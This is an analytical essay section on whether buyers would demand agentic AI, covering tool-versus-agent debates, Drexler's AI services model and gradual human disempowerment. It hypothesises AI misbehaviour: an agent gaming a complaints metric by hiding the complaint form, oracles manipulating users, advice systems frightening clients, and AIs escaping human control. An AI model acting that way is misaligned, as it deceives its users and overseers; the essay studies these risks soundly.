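The novelist William Hertling replied the same month in *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014). He agreed that there would be no sudden take-off, but he wrote that there was "no lack of incentive" to build AI as capable as a person. He first pointed to funding. Citing James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, he said that billions of dollars were already going into the effort, and he named the American BRAIN project and Europe's Human Brain Project. These were weak examples, because the American project paid mainly for instruments to study living brains, and the European one was largely an attempt to simulate a brain for science and medicine. Neither is much evidence that customers want a machine with its own aims.

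Hertling had better evidence on companionship. At a conference he had asked who would want Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, as a friend, and more than half the audience raised their hands. Raising a hand is easy, and people who go to talks about AI are probably keener on androids than most. But Hertling also pointed to lonely old people, and to patients who might prefer an artificial psychologist because it was cheaper, more convenient or more discreet. A companion that agreed with everything would be dull, so these buyers would want it at least to appear to have opinions. Naam had partly conceded this when he wrote that many people want "the semblance of sentience", although he thought they would prefer that the sentience not be real.

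Hertling's strongest point was that people already expect a self-driving car to show initiative by finding a faster route, avoiding an accident and perhaps going around a dangerous neighbourhood. Naam had used a car that refused to enter certain neighbourhoods as an example of what nobody wants. The two cars might take the same detour. Whether the passenger was grateful or annoyed would depend on whether the car avoided the neighbourhood for her sake or its own, which she might not be able to tell during the ride.

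Hertling's other example was an automated customer-service agent that has to please customers while keeping costs down. He thought it would need goals, the motivation to meet them and flexible ways of doing so, which he called "something like opinions and sentience". That goes too far, since a chess program pursues checkmate flexibly and nobody thinks it has feelings about the result. Still, he showed that companies would pay for software that pursues goals. So did Naam, who predicted lots of demand for an AI secretary that could take complex instructions, carry them out and deal with other people on its owner's behalf. Such a secretary would be an agent if it did all this without asking for approval at each step. Naam objected to machines that feel and have a will of their own, but he expected people to buy agents that don't.

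### What remains without sentience

An intelligence explosion requires machines that are good at design, whether or not they feel anything. In an article on the Singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers explicitly set consciousness aside by measuring intelligence only by what a system does. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online list of objections and answers, quoted that passage in reply to people who doubt that a computer can have a mind.

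Suppose a chip company can choose between two design programs that produce equally good chips, but one has feelings and sometimes asks for a day off. The company will buy the other one, as Stross and Naam would predict, and its next chip will be just as good. Their argument explains which kind of machine would take part in an intelligence explosion but gives no reason to think the explosion won't happen.

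Naam's own post contains a real case that is close to this. Intel, he wrote, uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then run better software for designing the next ones. He offered this as evidence that such a loop doesn't run away. It is also evidence that a company will pay for the loop, and that its customers will fund each round by buying the chips. Nobody at Intel had to want a sentient processor. (AI companies later paid for a more direct version, in which AI systems do part of the research on their successors.)

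Hanson had already made a similar objection in *Stross on Singularity*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias that called Stross's essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He thought most thoughtful believers in a Singularity would agree that engineers would design AI to be helpful and to avoid human failings. But he did not think AIs' many differences from humans revealed much about when they would arrive, how fast they would improve, whether the improvement would stay in one place, or how fast the world economy would grow as a result. He suspected that Stross disliked the believers' company more than he disagreed with their views.

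Alex Knapp, who wrote about technology for Forbes, came closer to filling the gap in the no-demand argument. According to a summary of the dispute published by the IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, he argued that even an AI at or above human level would be neither independent nor self-motivated, so it wouldn't improve itself in the way believers expected. If he was right, the no-demand argument would work after all, because buyers don't want machines with motives of their own, and without such motives there would be no intelligence explosion.

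Knapp's argument is weak because the motive for improving an AI can come from somebody else. An engineer who wants a better AI can tell the current one to help design it, even if that AI has no ambition. Schroeder's selfless AI treats its owner's needs as its own, so it would probably help an owner who wanted a cleverer assistant. Stross ruled out a machine that improves itself and acquires different motivations, but he didn't consider one that keeps the motivations it has. Self-improvement of that kind would still be an intelligence explosion. Whether it would also be a Singularity depends on whether people could still follow and direct what happened.

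Anissimov's reply to Knapp did little to settle whether anyone would pay for such a machine, because they were arguing about whether it could be built and whether people ought to support those who tried. *Singularity beef, day 2* (2011), a round-up in the science-fiction webzine Futurismic, covered the exchange. Knapp had said that much about human thinking was still unknown, and that the intelligence of apes, octopuses and parrots differs from ours in kind as well as in degree. Anissimov answered with statistical models of how the brain works and said that Knapp and Stross should be cheering on responsible work towards beneficial AI. He had also said that Stross believed human-level AI was impossible, a stronger claim than any Stross had made in writing.

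In the comments on Stross's essay, a reader mentioned the traditional argument that consciousness might be necessary for things people do want, such as a machine that understands speech, drives a car or plays chess. Demand for consciousness would then be derived demand, because drivers would accept it as part of a car that could drive itself. Someone replied that this looked increasingly unlikely, since machines could already do half the things on the list without consciousness.

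If only a conscious machine with goals of its own can design better AI, the no-demand argument still depends on buyers deciding that the trouble outweighs the benefit. Employers face a similar choice when they hire people, who ask for raises, argue about the direction of a project and sometimes refuse to work in certain neighbourhoods. Companies hire them anyway because nothing else can do the job. A laboratory might likewise put up with a lot of argument from a machine that could do ten years of research in one year.

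So the claim about sentience may well be true, but it has almost no bearing on an intelligence explosion. A narrower prediction about what people will order is sound. Buyers will choose an obedient machine over one with goals other than theirs, provided that both do the same work and buyers can tell them apart.

The second condition is hard to meet, because a machine can have ends that differ from its users' even if it has no feelings and nobody wanted it to have those ends. A company might tell Hertling's customer-service agent to reduce the number of complaints, and the agent might make the complaint form harder to find. The monthly report would show fewer complaints, so the company might well renew the contract.

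## 2012 to 2019: whether buyers would stay with simple tools

A customer-service software agent can hide the complaint form only because nobody has to approve the change first. If it could only propose the change, a manager might reject it. Step 2 of the no-demand argument assumes that a clever machine that makes suggestions for a person to decide on will serve buyers at least as well as one that acts on its own. Between 2012 and 2019, several writers debated whether it would.

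### Tool AI as the default

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, didn't recommend donating to the Singularity Institute. One of his objections was that the institute assumed a very intelligent machine would be an agent. He thought the natural default was a tool such as Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one.

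In his description, the two kinds of software differ only in their last instruction. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then takes that action, while the tool displays it with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Programmers can separate calculating from acting in almost all existing software, so he expected that they could also run artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task) as a tool. He thought a tool AGI would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent, because it would have no motive to trick anyone.

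But if the tool and the agent differ only in the last instruction, anyone who owns the tool can turn it into an agent by changing that instruction. Karnofsky's design gives owners a safe option but doesn't make the risky one hard to get, so the outcome depends on which version suits the owner.

Some people had told him that self-improvement requires an agent. He replied that engineers could run a tool through a set number of rounds of self-improvement to produce a better tool. Others worried that a tool would have to act to gather data. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend what to collect next, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable.

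It is sensible for an owner to drop approval requirements one at a time, each after the software has built a good record. This also turns a tool into an agent, because the owner will eventually have software that acts alone, without ever having decided to buy an agent.

The last objection was that teams would build agents to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky answered that a programmer who did this would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed, and that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This answer no longer relies on buyers' preferences as a safeguard, since security measures would be unnecessary if nobody wanted such agents. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has since made a fuller case for limiting AI to tools.

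### Advice that nobody can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied the same year. Most of his reply was about safety, but he also denied that most software consists of tools that only make suggestions. Computers rearrange their memory without the user's permission, cars adjust the fuel mixture and correct skids without the driver's, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought people overestimate how common suggestion tools are because those are the ones they see, and that elsewhere consulting a person is usually more trouble than it's worth.

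He also doubted that human approval would protect people from a very capable tool. Suppose a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer. If a doctor asks why, she may get an explanation that no human can verify, so she must either run years of trials or take the answer on trust. After a dozen good answers, she'll probably be inclined to trust the tool. Programmers could reward it for explanations that people accept, but people may accept false ones.

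Yudkowsky also did not think that a tool could be very capable and stay simple. Computer scientists had to do about thirty years of research and write new programs to show that 20 moves are enough to solve any Rubik's cube. A machine that outdid them would also have to do research and write programs. He thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that anyone could build a planner smarter than people without self-improvement. If he was right, a buyer who asks for the best available tool is asking for the product of a self-improving system, even if she doesn't know it.

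Nick Bostrom discussed tools and oracles (machines that only answer questions) in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Gwern's summary in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom agreed that people could easily confine an oracle and could sometimes check its answers with little effort. A finished sudoku, for example, takes a minute to check however long it took to solve. But an oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or influence events to make them easier to predict. Even an oracle that worked perfectly could give its operator immense power over everybody else. The operator would then get exactly what he paid for, and the harm to others would be an externality.

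Bostrom warned that ordinary software tools seem safe partly because they aren't capable enough to find alarming plans. Google Maps has never proposed closing a school to relieve the morning traffic because it searches only for routes. A much stronger search would cover more options, and it might also have to manage itself by deciding where to look and how to use its computing power. At some point it would be hard to say whether the search was still a tool.

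*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the owner's interests. The owner asks the tool for the best plan within his means. A good plan uses his resources well, and the AI is one of the most effective of them, so the best plan may well be to let the AI run things. The argument doesn't require the machine to deceive anyone or have its own goals, because the advice could be honest and the owner could be right to take it.

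Karnofsky wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that he had at first guessed that experts had strong reasons not to worry about AI risk, and had considered the difference between tools and agents a strong candidate. He changed his mind as he got to know AI researchers and saw how people received Bostrom's book.

All of this makes tools look less safe, but a cautious buyer might still prefer them. A doctor who can't check a machine's advice can't check its actions either, and with a tool she at least has time to ask a colleague. Anyone claiming that buyers would abandon tools had to show that tools cost more or do worse work.

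### What approval costs

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in a 2016 essay, which he has since revised, that agents are better than tools on both counts.

His argument about cost relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process can never save more time than that part took. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed, and a rival without the person will reach every bargain first. As machines get faster, the person takes up a growing share of the total time, so the gain from removing her grows.

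Suppose a machine needs 1 minute for a job of 20 steps, and a person spends 3 minutes approving each step. The job then takes 61 minutes. Without approval it takes 1 minute, but 5 percent of jobs end in a failure that costs 10 hours to put right. That adds 30 minutes on average, so the unapproved job costs 31 minutes, about half as much. (These figures are invented, and they assume that the person would have caught every failure.)

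Approval takes an hour here and saves an average of 5 percent of the time a failure would waste, so it is worthwhile only if a failure would waste more than 20 hours. If the owner bears only half of that loss, approval is worthwhile for him only above 40 hours. If a failure would waste 30 hours in all, approval would save everyone together 90 minutes on average, but it would save the owner only 45, so he skips it.

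Better machines raise the threshold further. If only 1 percent of jobs fail, approval is worthwhile only when a failure wastes more than 100 hours. If 5 percent of jobs fail but the person approving them misses half of the failures, the threshold rises from 20 hours to 40.

People who approve machines' choices seem to get worse at it as the machines improve, at least relative to the machines. Gwern described this in contests where people played chess alongside programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players picked from the moves the program suggested. From about 2007, players increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who stop practising a skill also lose the ability to notice when the machine is wrong, as drivers do when they follow a navigation system.

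Owners can misjudge the threshold even when they bear the loss. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour, nearly destroying the company. Gwern wasn't very surprised, because he thought no high-speed trading firm could keep many people in the loop and stay profitable. Having a person approve every trade would have prevented the loss, but would also have put Knight out of high-speed trading.

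A person could also approve only some of the steps. Suppose two of the 20 steps cause four-fifths of the failures, and the person approves only those two.

| Steps a person approves | Machine and approval time | Average cost of failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 61 minutes | 0 minutes | 61 minutes |
| None | 1 minute | 30 minutes | 31 minutes |
| The 2 riskiest | 7 minutes | 6 minutes | 13 minutes |

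The last arrangement, in which a person approves only the risky steps, is by far the cheapest. Many companies already handle invoices this way, with software paying the small ones automatically and a manager approving the large ones. Software that carries out 18 of 20 steps alone and stops at the two where a mistake would do the most harm is still an agent. The approach works as long as someone can tell in advance which steps are risky, which may be the hardest part of an unfamiliar job.

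Gwern also argued that customers want results and only put up with advice. A passenger wants to be at her destination without having driven there, and directions are a substitute for that. He accepted that laws and the fear of rare disasters might slow the move to agents or even stop it, but he expected the pressure to remain. (Companies have since put agents to work widely, because "it makes business sense" and users want them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.)

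### Whether acting makes software cleverer

The other, less obvious half of Gwern's case is his claim that agents are better than tools even at answering questions, which is what tools are designed to do.

He offered a short proof. An agent can always choose to only communicate, which makes it a tool, so it does at least as well as the tool, and better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act. A game-playing program can get that experience from a million practice games, but a hospital can't let a surgical robot learn by trial and error which operations to decline.

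Most of his evidence concerns actions inside the computer. A program that recognises images does better if it can choose which parts of a picture to study closely, and it uses less computation if it can decide how long to work on each picture. It also learns faster if it can pick its own training examples. For example, a program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat would learn little from another dog but a lot from another cat.

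A program that can choose its own examples may need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which an alloy starts to crack. If it gets test results at random temperatures, it will need about a thousand of them to get within about a degree. If it can choose each test, it can try 500 degrees, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range until it gets that close in ten tests. Gwern reported that in the simplest cases, choosing examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly the logarithm of 1/ε.

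Taking actions also lets a program learn things that nobody could have shown it. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. That made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it reached positions that no human game had contained.

The same reasoning applies to the design of AI. Researchers had long adjusted their programs' settings by hand, but by 2016 some were using programs to choose the settings and even the overall design. Gwern described how a company like Google could turn this into a service. A customer would upload data and state how much money each kind of error costs. A master program would then design a suitable system, getting better at design with every job. Each customer would want only an ordinary product, such as software that sorts photographs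 of faulty parts, but their payments would together fund a self-improving system.

Gwern showed that buyers have good reasons to let software act, both in the world and within its own training. He admitted that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train, though he expected their advantage to grow with time. His essay doesn't show, however, that buyers would knowingly pay for a machine that works against them. A program that chooses which photograph to study next is acting, but that doesn't give it goals different from its owner's.

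His argument still weakens step 2, because it changes the comparison a buyer has to make. A tool might be worth $60,000 a year to a company, while an agent does $100,000 worth of work a year but wastes $15,000 of it on things nobody asked for. The agent's ends differ slightly from its owner's, but it is still worth $25,000 a year more than the tool. The company would prefer an agent that wasted nothing, but if nobody sells one, it will buy the flawed one.

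### Self-improvement without a single agent

The natural answer to Gwern is to offer buyers the benefits of a machine that can act, but without giving it goals of its own. Eric Drexler, whose earlier plan for confining superhuman machines Vinge had thought hopeless, proposed this at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It is the strongest version of the no-demand argument.

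Drexler started from how laboratories develop AI. The work consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as devising training methods, writing tests, searching for better designs and laying out chips. No single task requires a machine that can do everything, so a laboratory can automate them one by one. He reasoned that if it can automate any of them, it can eventually automate all of them. AI would then be improving AI at a pace with "no obvious limits", without any program rewriting itself.

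He called the result comprehensive AI services. One of these services would develop new ones, so he thought a self-transforming agent would have nothing extra to offer. People value AI for what it does, whether driving a car, caring for a patient or designing a spacecraft. If no existing service does what a customer wants, the development service can build one. Any technology that could produce a self-transforming agent could more easily produce or upgrade such services. The agent would therefore be harder to make, and it would also be riskier to own.

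Drexler's services include agents that do bounded tasks, meaning tasks with limited aims, resources and time. Nearly everything in Gwern's essay fits within those limits, since a program can choose its own training examples for a week and then stop.

The services model also makes it easier for buyers to know what they have bought. Drexler pointed out that AI developers routinely separate learning from use. They can gather data from many copies of a program, train a new version in one place, test it and then release it. Each release can stay the same until the next, so a buyer who tested the January version can still be using it in June.

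Drexler didn't expect the parts of such a system to develop ambitions either. Intensive training for a task tends to remove whatever uses resources without helping, so the components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". But the task can be the wrong one, as it was for the complaint-form agent. Drexler knew about this problem and compared it to news that spreads whether or not it is true, and to food that stimulates the appetite whether or not it is healthy.

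He also had an answer to the burden of approval. Basic AI research produces methods and components that don't directly affect the outside world, so people can watch it from outside without approving each step. Products do affect the world, but their developers have to consult people anyway to find out what they want, and removing this human guidance would make the products worse.

Drexler distinguished between tactical and strategic decisions made once a product is in use. He expected people to hand over tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles and trading shares, because speed is decisive there. In strategy, speed matters less and mistakes do more harm, and a machine that could make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options. For example, American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, although it provides for very fast retaliation. He therefore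 expected senior people to keep the big decisions for themselves. This is again the cheapest row of the table, with strategy as the risky steps.

Drexler strongly supports step 2 but seriously weakens step 4, the claim that a Singularity needs somebody to choose a self-improving system with ends of its own. He called the automation of AI research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and on his account companies would follow that path for ordinary commercial reasons. Anyone who cites him to show that buyers don't need a machine with ends of its own also has to accept the intelligence explosion he describes.

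Drexler thought that people watching from outside could keep control of such an explosion, in which case it wouldn't be a Singularity. They could presumably stop the research whenever they liked. But if a laboratory produced ten years of results in a month, they might not understand the results well enough to know when to stop.

### Who would still want an agent

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, read most of Drexler's report and talked to him several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought the ideas were important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. He revised his summary of Drexler's position after Drexler commented on early drafts, so at least some of their disagreement remained after they had discussed it directly.

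Drexler had written that services such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design would, or readily could, run on substantially distinct systems. A month later, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, a program trained to predict text. Its successors posed a difficulty for Drexler's view because a single model could do many different jobs. Four years later, he admitted that these models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, though he thought his abstract picture still fitted quite well.

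His case is reasonable because it depends more on tasks being limited than on knowledge being limited. The report had already pointed out that translation is a bounded task even though a good translator needs to know a great deal about the world. But turning a general model into an agent takes much less work than turning a translation program into one. The translation program would need many new abilities first, while the general model may need little more than an instruction and an internet connection.

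The services model also neglects buyers who simply want more money. A commenter on LessWrong argued that they would find enormous value in an agent that earned money by whatever means it could find, with hardly any supervision. Separate services could do all the productive work in the economy without offering this. Drexler's framework would allow an agent with a budget, a list of permitted markets and a year to work in, but the owner sets those limits. Each one he removes may raise his profit, and other people may bear much of the added risk.

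*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* raises the more general worry that anyone who can build a well-behaved AGI can probably build a badly behaved one by the same methods, whether or not tools were among its components. The post doesn't treat this as a reason to give up on tools, since every other approach seems to carry the same danger. It quotes a later disclaimer in which Drexler wrote that the importance of concerns about agents was "assumed, not debated".

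Drexler had already conceded the main point in his 2019 report. He wrote that the practical incentives to build AGI agents were surprisingly weak, but that people would want them anyway because of scientific curiosity and long-standing aspirations. Advanced services would also make them easier to build. He therefore thought AGI would probably arrive "unless actively prevented".

That refutes step 3 in its strict form and makes the weaker version of the argument less reassuring. If services make a self-transforming agent cheap enough, the reader of Stross's blog who said he would build one tomorrow might be able to afford it. Drexler hoped that by then equally capable security services could contain whatever such people built. He may be right, but safety would then depend on a good defence, and weak demand would only give people time to prepare it.

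Some buyers with ordinary wants could also end up with a harmful machine. Yudkowsky had worried about tools that persuade people with false explanations. Suppose a financial plan would be worth $10,000 to a client if she followed it, and there is a 30 percent chance that she will. A program that scores its advice by the expected result gives the plan $3,000. If it could frighten her enough to raise the chance to 90 percent, the score would rise to $9,000, so training on that score would reward frightening her. To prevent this, Drexler proposed scoring the advice by what would happen if she followed it. The plan would then score $10,000 whether or not she was frightened, so training would not reward manipulating her.

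However, the developer decides which score to use. Drexler warned that if developers measure success by demand for their systems' advice, competition will favour advice that appeals to people over advice that helps them. A client can tell within minutes which of two advisers she finds more convincing, but may need twenty years to learn which was right about her pension. If she chooses the more convincing one, she is behaving as buyers do in step 1.

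## 2016 to 2025: whether an economy could stop serving people

The no-demand argument requires every chain of companies to end with a person who decides how to spend her money, even if she decides badly. If all production exists to satisfy people, directly or indirectly, machines that satisfied nobody would eventually run out of customers. Between 2016 and 2025, several writers described economies in which production continues even though most or all people have stopped mattering as customers.

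### Where the human buyer drops out

In *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander described a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the human race, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. Alexander then removed these people one at a time. A program designs the batteries, robots replace the workers, a superintelligent program replaces the chief executive, and an investment fund run by an algorithm buys the shares. Each change makes financial sense, so an ordinary company might make all of them.

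At this point the mother is still the final buyer, and her money pays for the rest of the chain. A mine sells lithium to the battery company, which sells batteries to a car maker, which sells her a car. In Alexander's last step she disappears too, and the money circulates among companies with no person involved. The batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials. The truck maker pays for batteries with money from a haulage firm, which gets its money from the mine for carrying lithium, and the mine gets its money from the battery company.

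Real economies contain circles like this. For example, coal mines use steel and steelworks use coal, but most of the steel goes into things people pay for, such as bridges and refrigerators. In Alexander's economy, every supply chain is a closed circle, and none of the output goes to people.

His simplest version had two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. Suppose a robot can produce 12 tonnes of steel before it wears out, and building one takes 10 tonnes. Ten robots produce 120 tonnes, enough for 12 new robots, so the pair grows by 20 percent a round without selling anything to anyone else. If building a robot takes 15 tonnes, ten robots produce only enough steel for eight, and the loop dies out unless somebody outside supports it. These figures are invented, and they leave out energy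 and land. A closed loop can survive without outside customers if it makes more of its own inputs than it uses up.

It also needs an owner who doesn't take the surplus. The owner of the growing pair could instead sell two of every twelve robots and live on the proceeds, and the loop would stay the same size. That fits Alexander's view that nobody would finance a closed loop on purpose. He also thought people should be the "stockholders of last resort", because a person must have invested in the first company, but he wasn't sure.

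The remaining possibility was an accident. Alexander pointed to two pricing programs that had pushed a book on fly genetics above $20 million. This shows how quickly two simple programs can produce prices unrelated to anything a customer wants, but the loop used only some computing time. If two companies kept buying real steel and electricity, the purchases would show up in somebody's accounts. But Alexander noted that a single self-sustaining loop would be enough.

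A reader signing as Graeme answered that companies could replace managers and investors with software, but not seven billion consumers. He also thought the economy could change only as fast as people put AIs in charge of things, which would give people chances to choose something else.

People can also lose control of a company that has plenty of human customers. Alexander imagined a ride-hailing app that takes payment in Bitcoin, keeps a little of each fare, and offers that money to anyone who lends the app computing power. A government that banned the app could arrest the programmer, but it would have to arrest every driver and passenger to destroy the business. The passengers get what they want, so step 1 of the no-demand argument holds, but their demand keeps the company in business without giving anyone the power to direct it.

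### Companies that pay nobody

*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) gave a reason to expect companies without human owners to spread. The paper is a thought experiment which assumes that superintelligent machines exist, that they do exactly what markets reward, and that governments support markets but otherwise do not intervene.

A firm grows mainly by reinvesting its retained earnings, which are what remains of its output after wages, taxes, wear and tear, and the dividends and interest it pays to households. Any payment to a person leaves less to reinvest, so firms that pay people less will tend to outgrow the rest. Firms whose AIs behave as if they valued growth will end up with most of the economy, even if nobody programmed the AIs to value it.

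Suppose two equally large firms each earn 10 percent a year on their assets. One reinvests everything, and the other pays half its earnings to households. After 50 years, the first is 117 times its original size and the second about 11 times, so the second firm's share of their combined assets has fallen from half to 9 percent. Pueyo argued that, in the extreme case, households would receive no profits and at most a subsistence wage, and demand would consist almost entirely of firms' own investment. People who still drew profits would be "parasitic", and competition would probably get rid of them.

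The argument is weak because reinvested profits still belong to the shareholders. Berkshire Hathaway paid no dividends for decades under Warren Buffett, but its owners became rich because they could sell their shares. So the argument works only for firms that no person ultimately owns. Pueyo mentioned nonprofits and firms owned by other firms, but most chains of ownership end in people.

One eccentric founder could still create an exception by leaving ownership of a company to the company itself. If the company started at a thousandth of the size of the rest of the economy and grew by 10 percent a year while the rest grew by 5, it would take about 150 years to catch up. Governments would have that long to change the law, or much less time if machines made everything grow faster.

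### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a broader argument that doesn't depend on ownerless companies. (A version appeared as *Position* at ICML, a machine-learning conference.) They argued that people influence the economy, culture and the state explicitly, such as by voting or choosing what to buy. People also have influence because these systems have needed them to function, and so have had to suit people at least moderately well. AI that replaces human work could weaken both kinds of influence.

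Firms need workers and have to pay them, and workers spend their pay on things they want. An island of 100 people might produce $10 million worth of goods a year, with $6 million going to wages, shared equally, and $4 million to the ten people who own all the companies. The other 90 can spend $5.4 million between them, so shops stock plenty of ordinary shoes. If machines took over all the work, the whole $10 million would go to the ten owners. The shops would still serve people, but the other 90 could no longer buy anything.

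Culture has had a similar constraint. A way of life that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out with them. Once machines do the work and produce most of what people read and watch, ideas that harm people could spread without that constraint.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies and its labour from machines has less reason to care what citizens think. Oil revenue has already had some of this effect, and many governments that depend on it are poorly accountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. That is mildly encouraging, since many countries will also be democracies when machines take over this work.

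Kulveit and colleagues thought failures in one system could cause failures in the others. People who lose their wages could vote for the state to share out the machines' income, but they would then depend on the state for everything, at the same time as it stopped depending on them. Companies that no longer need workers could also pay for campaigns and entertainment that make the change seem natural.

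The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. In the absolute kind, they struggle to meet basic needs. Rising prices could turn the first into the second. Pueyo pointed out that a tiny share of an enormous economy is worth little if food stays scarce and other uses compete for the same resources, as biofuel crops already do. For example, if a pension doubles but automated companies bid up the price of farmland tenfold, the pensioner may have trouble buying bread.

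Kulveit and colleagues also discussed the "production web", a scenario from the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies come to trade mainly with one another. This scenario resembles Alexander's economy, but the rest of the paper's argument doesn't depend on closed loops. Most of the islanders are powerless even though every product on the island goes to a person.

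### Owners, taxes and votes

The most substantial criticism of the paper is a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. The writer accepted that people might stop earning wages but didn't see why machines would end up with the money. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, those wages may fall to the cost of running an AI, because it is easy to make more of them. If AIs earn more than that, governments can tax the income at over 50 percent and give the proceeds to people. The writer thought a few people would likely become extremely powerful, and considered this a serious danger but a different one from the paper's.

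History gives some reason to doubt that owning capital is enough. In 1750, landowners held most of Britain's capital and dominated its politics, but over the next two centuries they became a minor force, even though the industrial revolution needed huge investment. Much of the new wealth came from factories and railways, and many industrialists started small and reinvested their own profits, so a landowner couldn't buy a share of everything. Even if people lose only 1 percent of their share of the economy in each round of investment, that share halves after 69 rounds.

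But the landowners lost out to other people. A machine can take the industrialist's place only if the law lets it own property or if its owner stops paying attention. Letting machines own property would be a political decision, and nobody has an obvious commercial reason to press for it. Inattentive owners seem more likely, since shareholders already know far less about a company than its managers do. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests that people could have superhuman AIs invest for them, which 18th-century landowners could not. That solves the problem if the AIs are honest, but a client would find it very hard to catch a dishonest one.

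Property and taxes also depend on a state that enforces them. A worker who loses her savings today can still earn a living, but she couldn't if machines did all the work. People can also keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide how to spend the revenue. This example is reassuring in one respect, because English kings noticed they were losing control. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed. People who own the machines would presumably resist too, and at first they'd have much better weapons.

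The notes make the same point about leaders. A few dozen people run the most important governments and AI companies. If their AI gives them accurate information, they'll learn that they are about to lose power, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. After a couple of days with the paper, the writer guessed that a future in which developers can make AI do what they want but everybody still loses power was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals. The argument about leaders is persuasive if there are two or three leading developers but less so if there are twenty, and even leaders who want a deal may disagree about how to share the gains.

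The writer then tried to make the best version of the argument and found it more convincing than expected. This version involves about 20 leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms that adapt the models for customers. AIs that pursue their own preferences some of the time give their users a competitive advantage, so people use them and adopt beliefs that justify it. For example, they might say they have no right to judge an AI that wants to make paperclips. Most customers prefer AIs that play down the long-term risk. Cautious people keep some money in the stock market, but their share shrinks.

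This scenario directly challenges step 2 of the no-demand argument. Buyers know that the machines have goals of their own and choose them anyway, just as a company might put up with an agent's waste because the agent still earns it more than a tool would. But the scenario depends on the misbehaving machines being more profitable than obedient ones, and the notes give no reason why they would be. If an obedient machine could do the same work, competition would favour it.

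Gradual change should also give people time to react. The notes recommend leaving much of the problem until it becomes clearer, partly because everyone would have a strong incentive to solve it and better AI to help. Waiting is sensible only if people still have enough influence by then. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a blog post that welcomed the paper, is gloomier. Its writer knew of no good proposed solution and thought all the known options seemed horrible.

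### Households that need no customers

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) described how power might become concentrated. He presented his scenario as a worst case with a low probability. He named three developments that could drive it: a few AI companies could absorb much of the world economy, elites could stop needing other people's work, and human skills could collapse. He also described in some detail how rich families might stop using markets, which is when elites would need other people least.

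A feudal lord depended on his steward, butcher and blacksmith, and on the peasants who grew his food. A modern family that owns a car factory depends on customers, because it has to sell cars to pay for food, clothes and a gardener. Carvalho argued that if robots became good enough, the family could convert the factory to make household robots that would grow its food and tend its garden, and it would no longer need to sell anything.

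That would also leave little for the government to tax. Suppose the factory used to earn $1 million a year. A 25 percent company tax took $250,000, and a 20 percent tax on dividends took another $150,000. The family spent the remaining $600,000 on staff, who paid 20 percent of it, or $120,000, in income tax. The government collected $520,000 in total. After the conversion there are no sales, dividends or staff, so these taxes raise nothing. The government could tax the land or the robots instead, as England once taxed windows, but it would have to impose the tax on people who no longer need its other citizens.

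In Carvalho's account, European elites shared power and wealth in the 19th and 20th centuries partly because strikes and riots would have stopped production. Once machines do the producing, that reason disappears, and the rich have no material interest in paying for schools, pensions or a basic income. Pueyo had been more hopeful about elites, because the machines in Pueyo's thought experiment also replace owners and managers, who therefore have a selfish reason to support limits.

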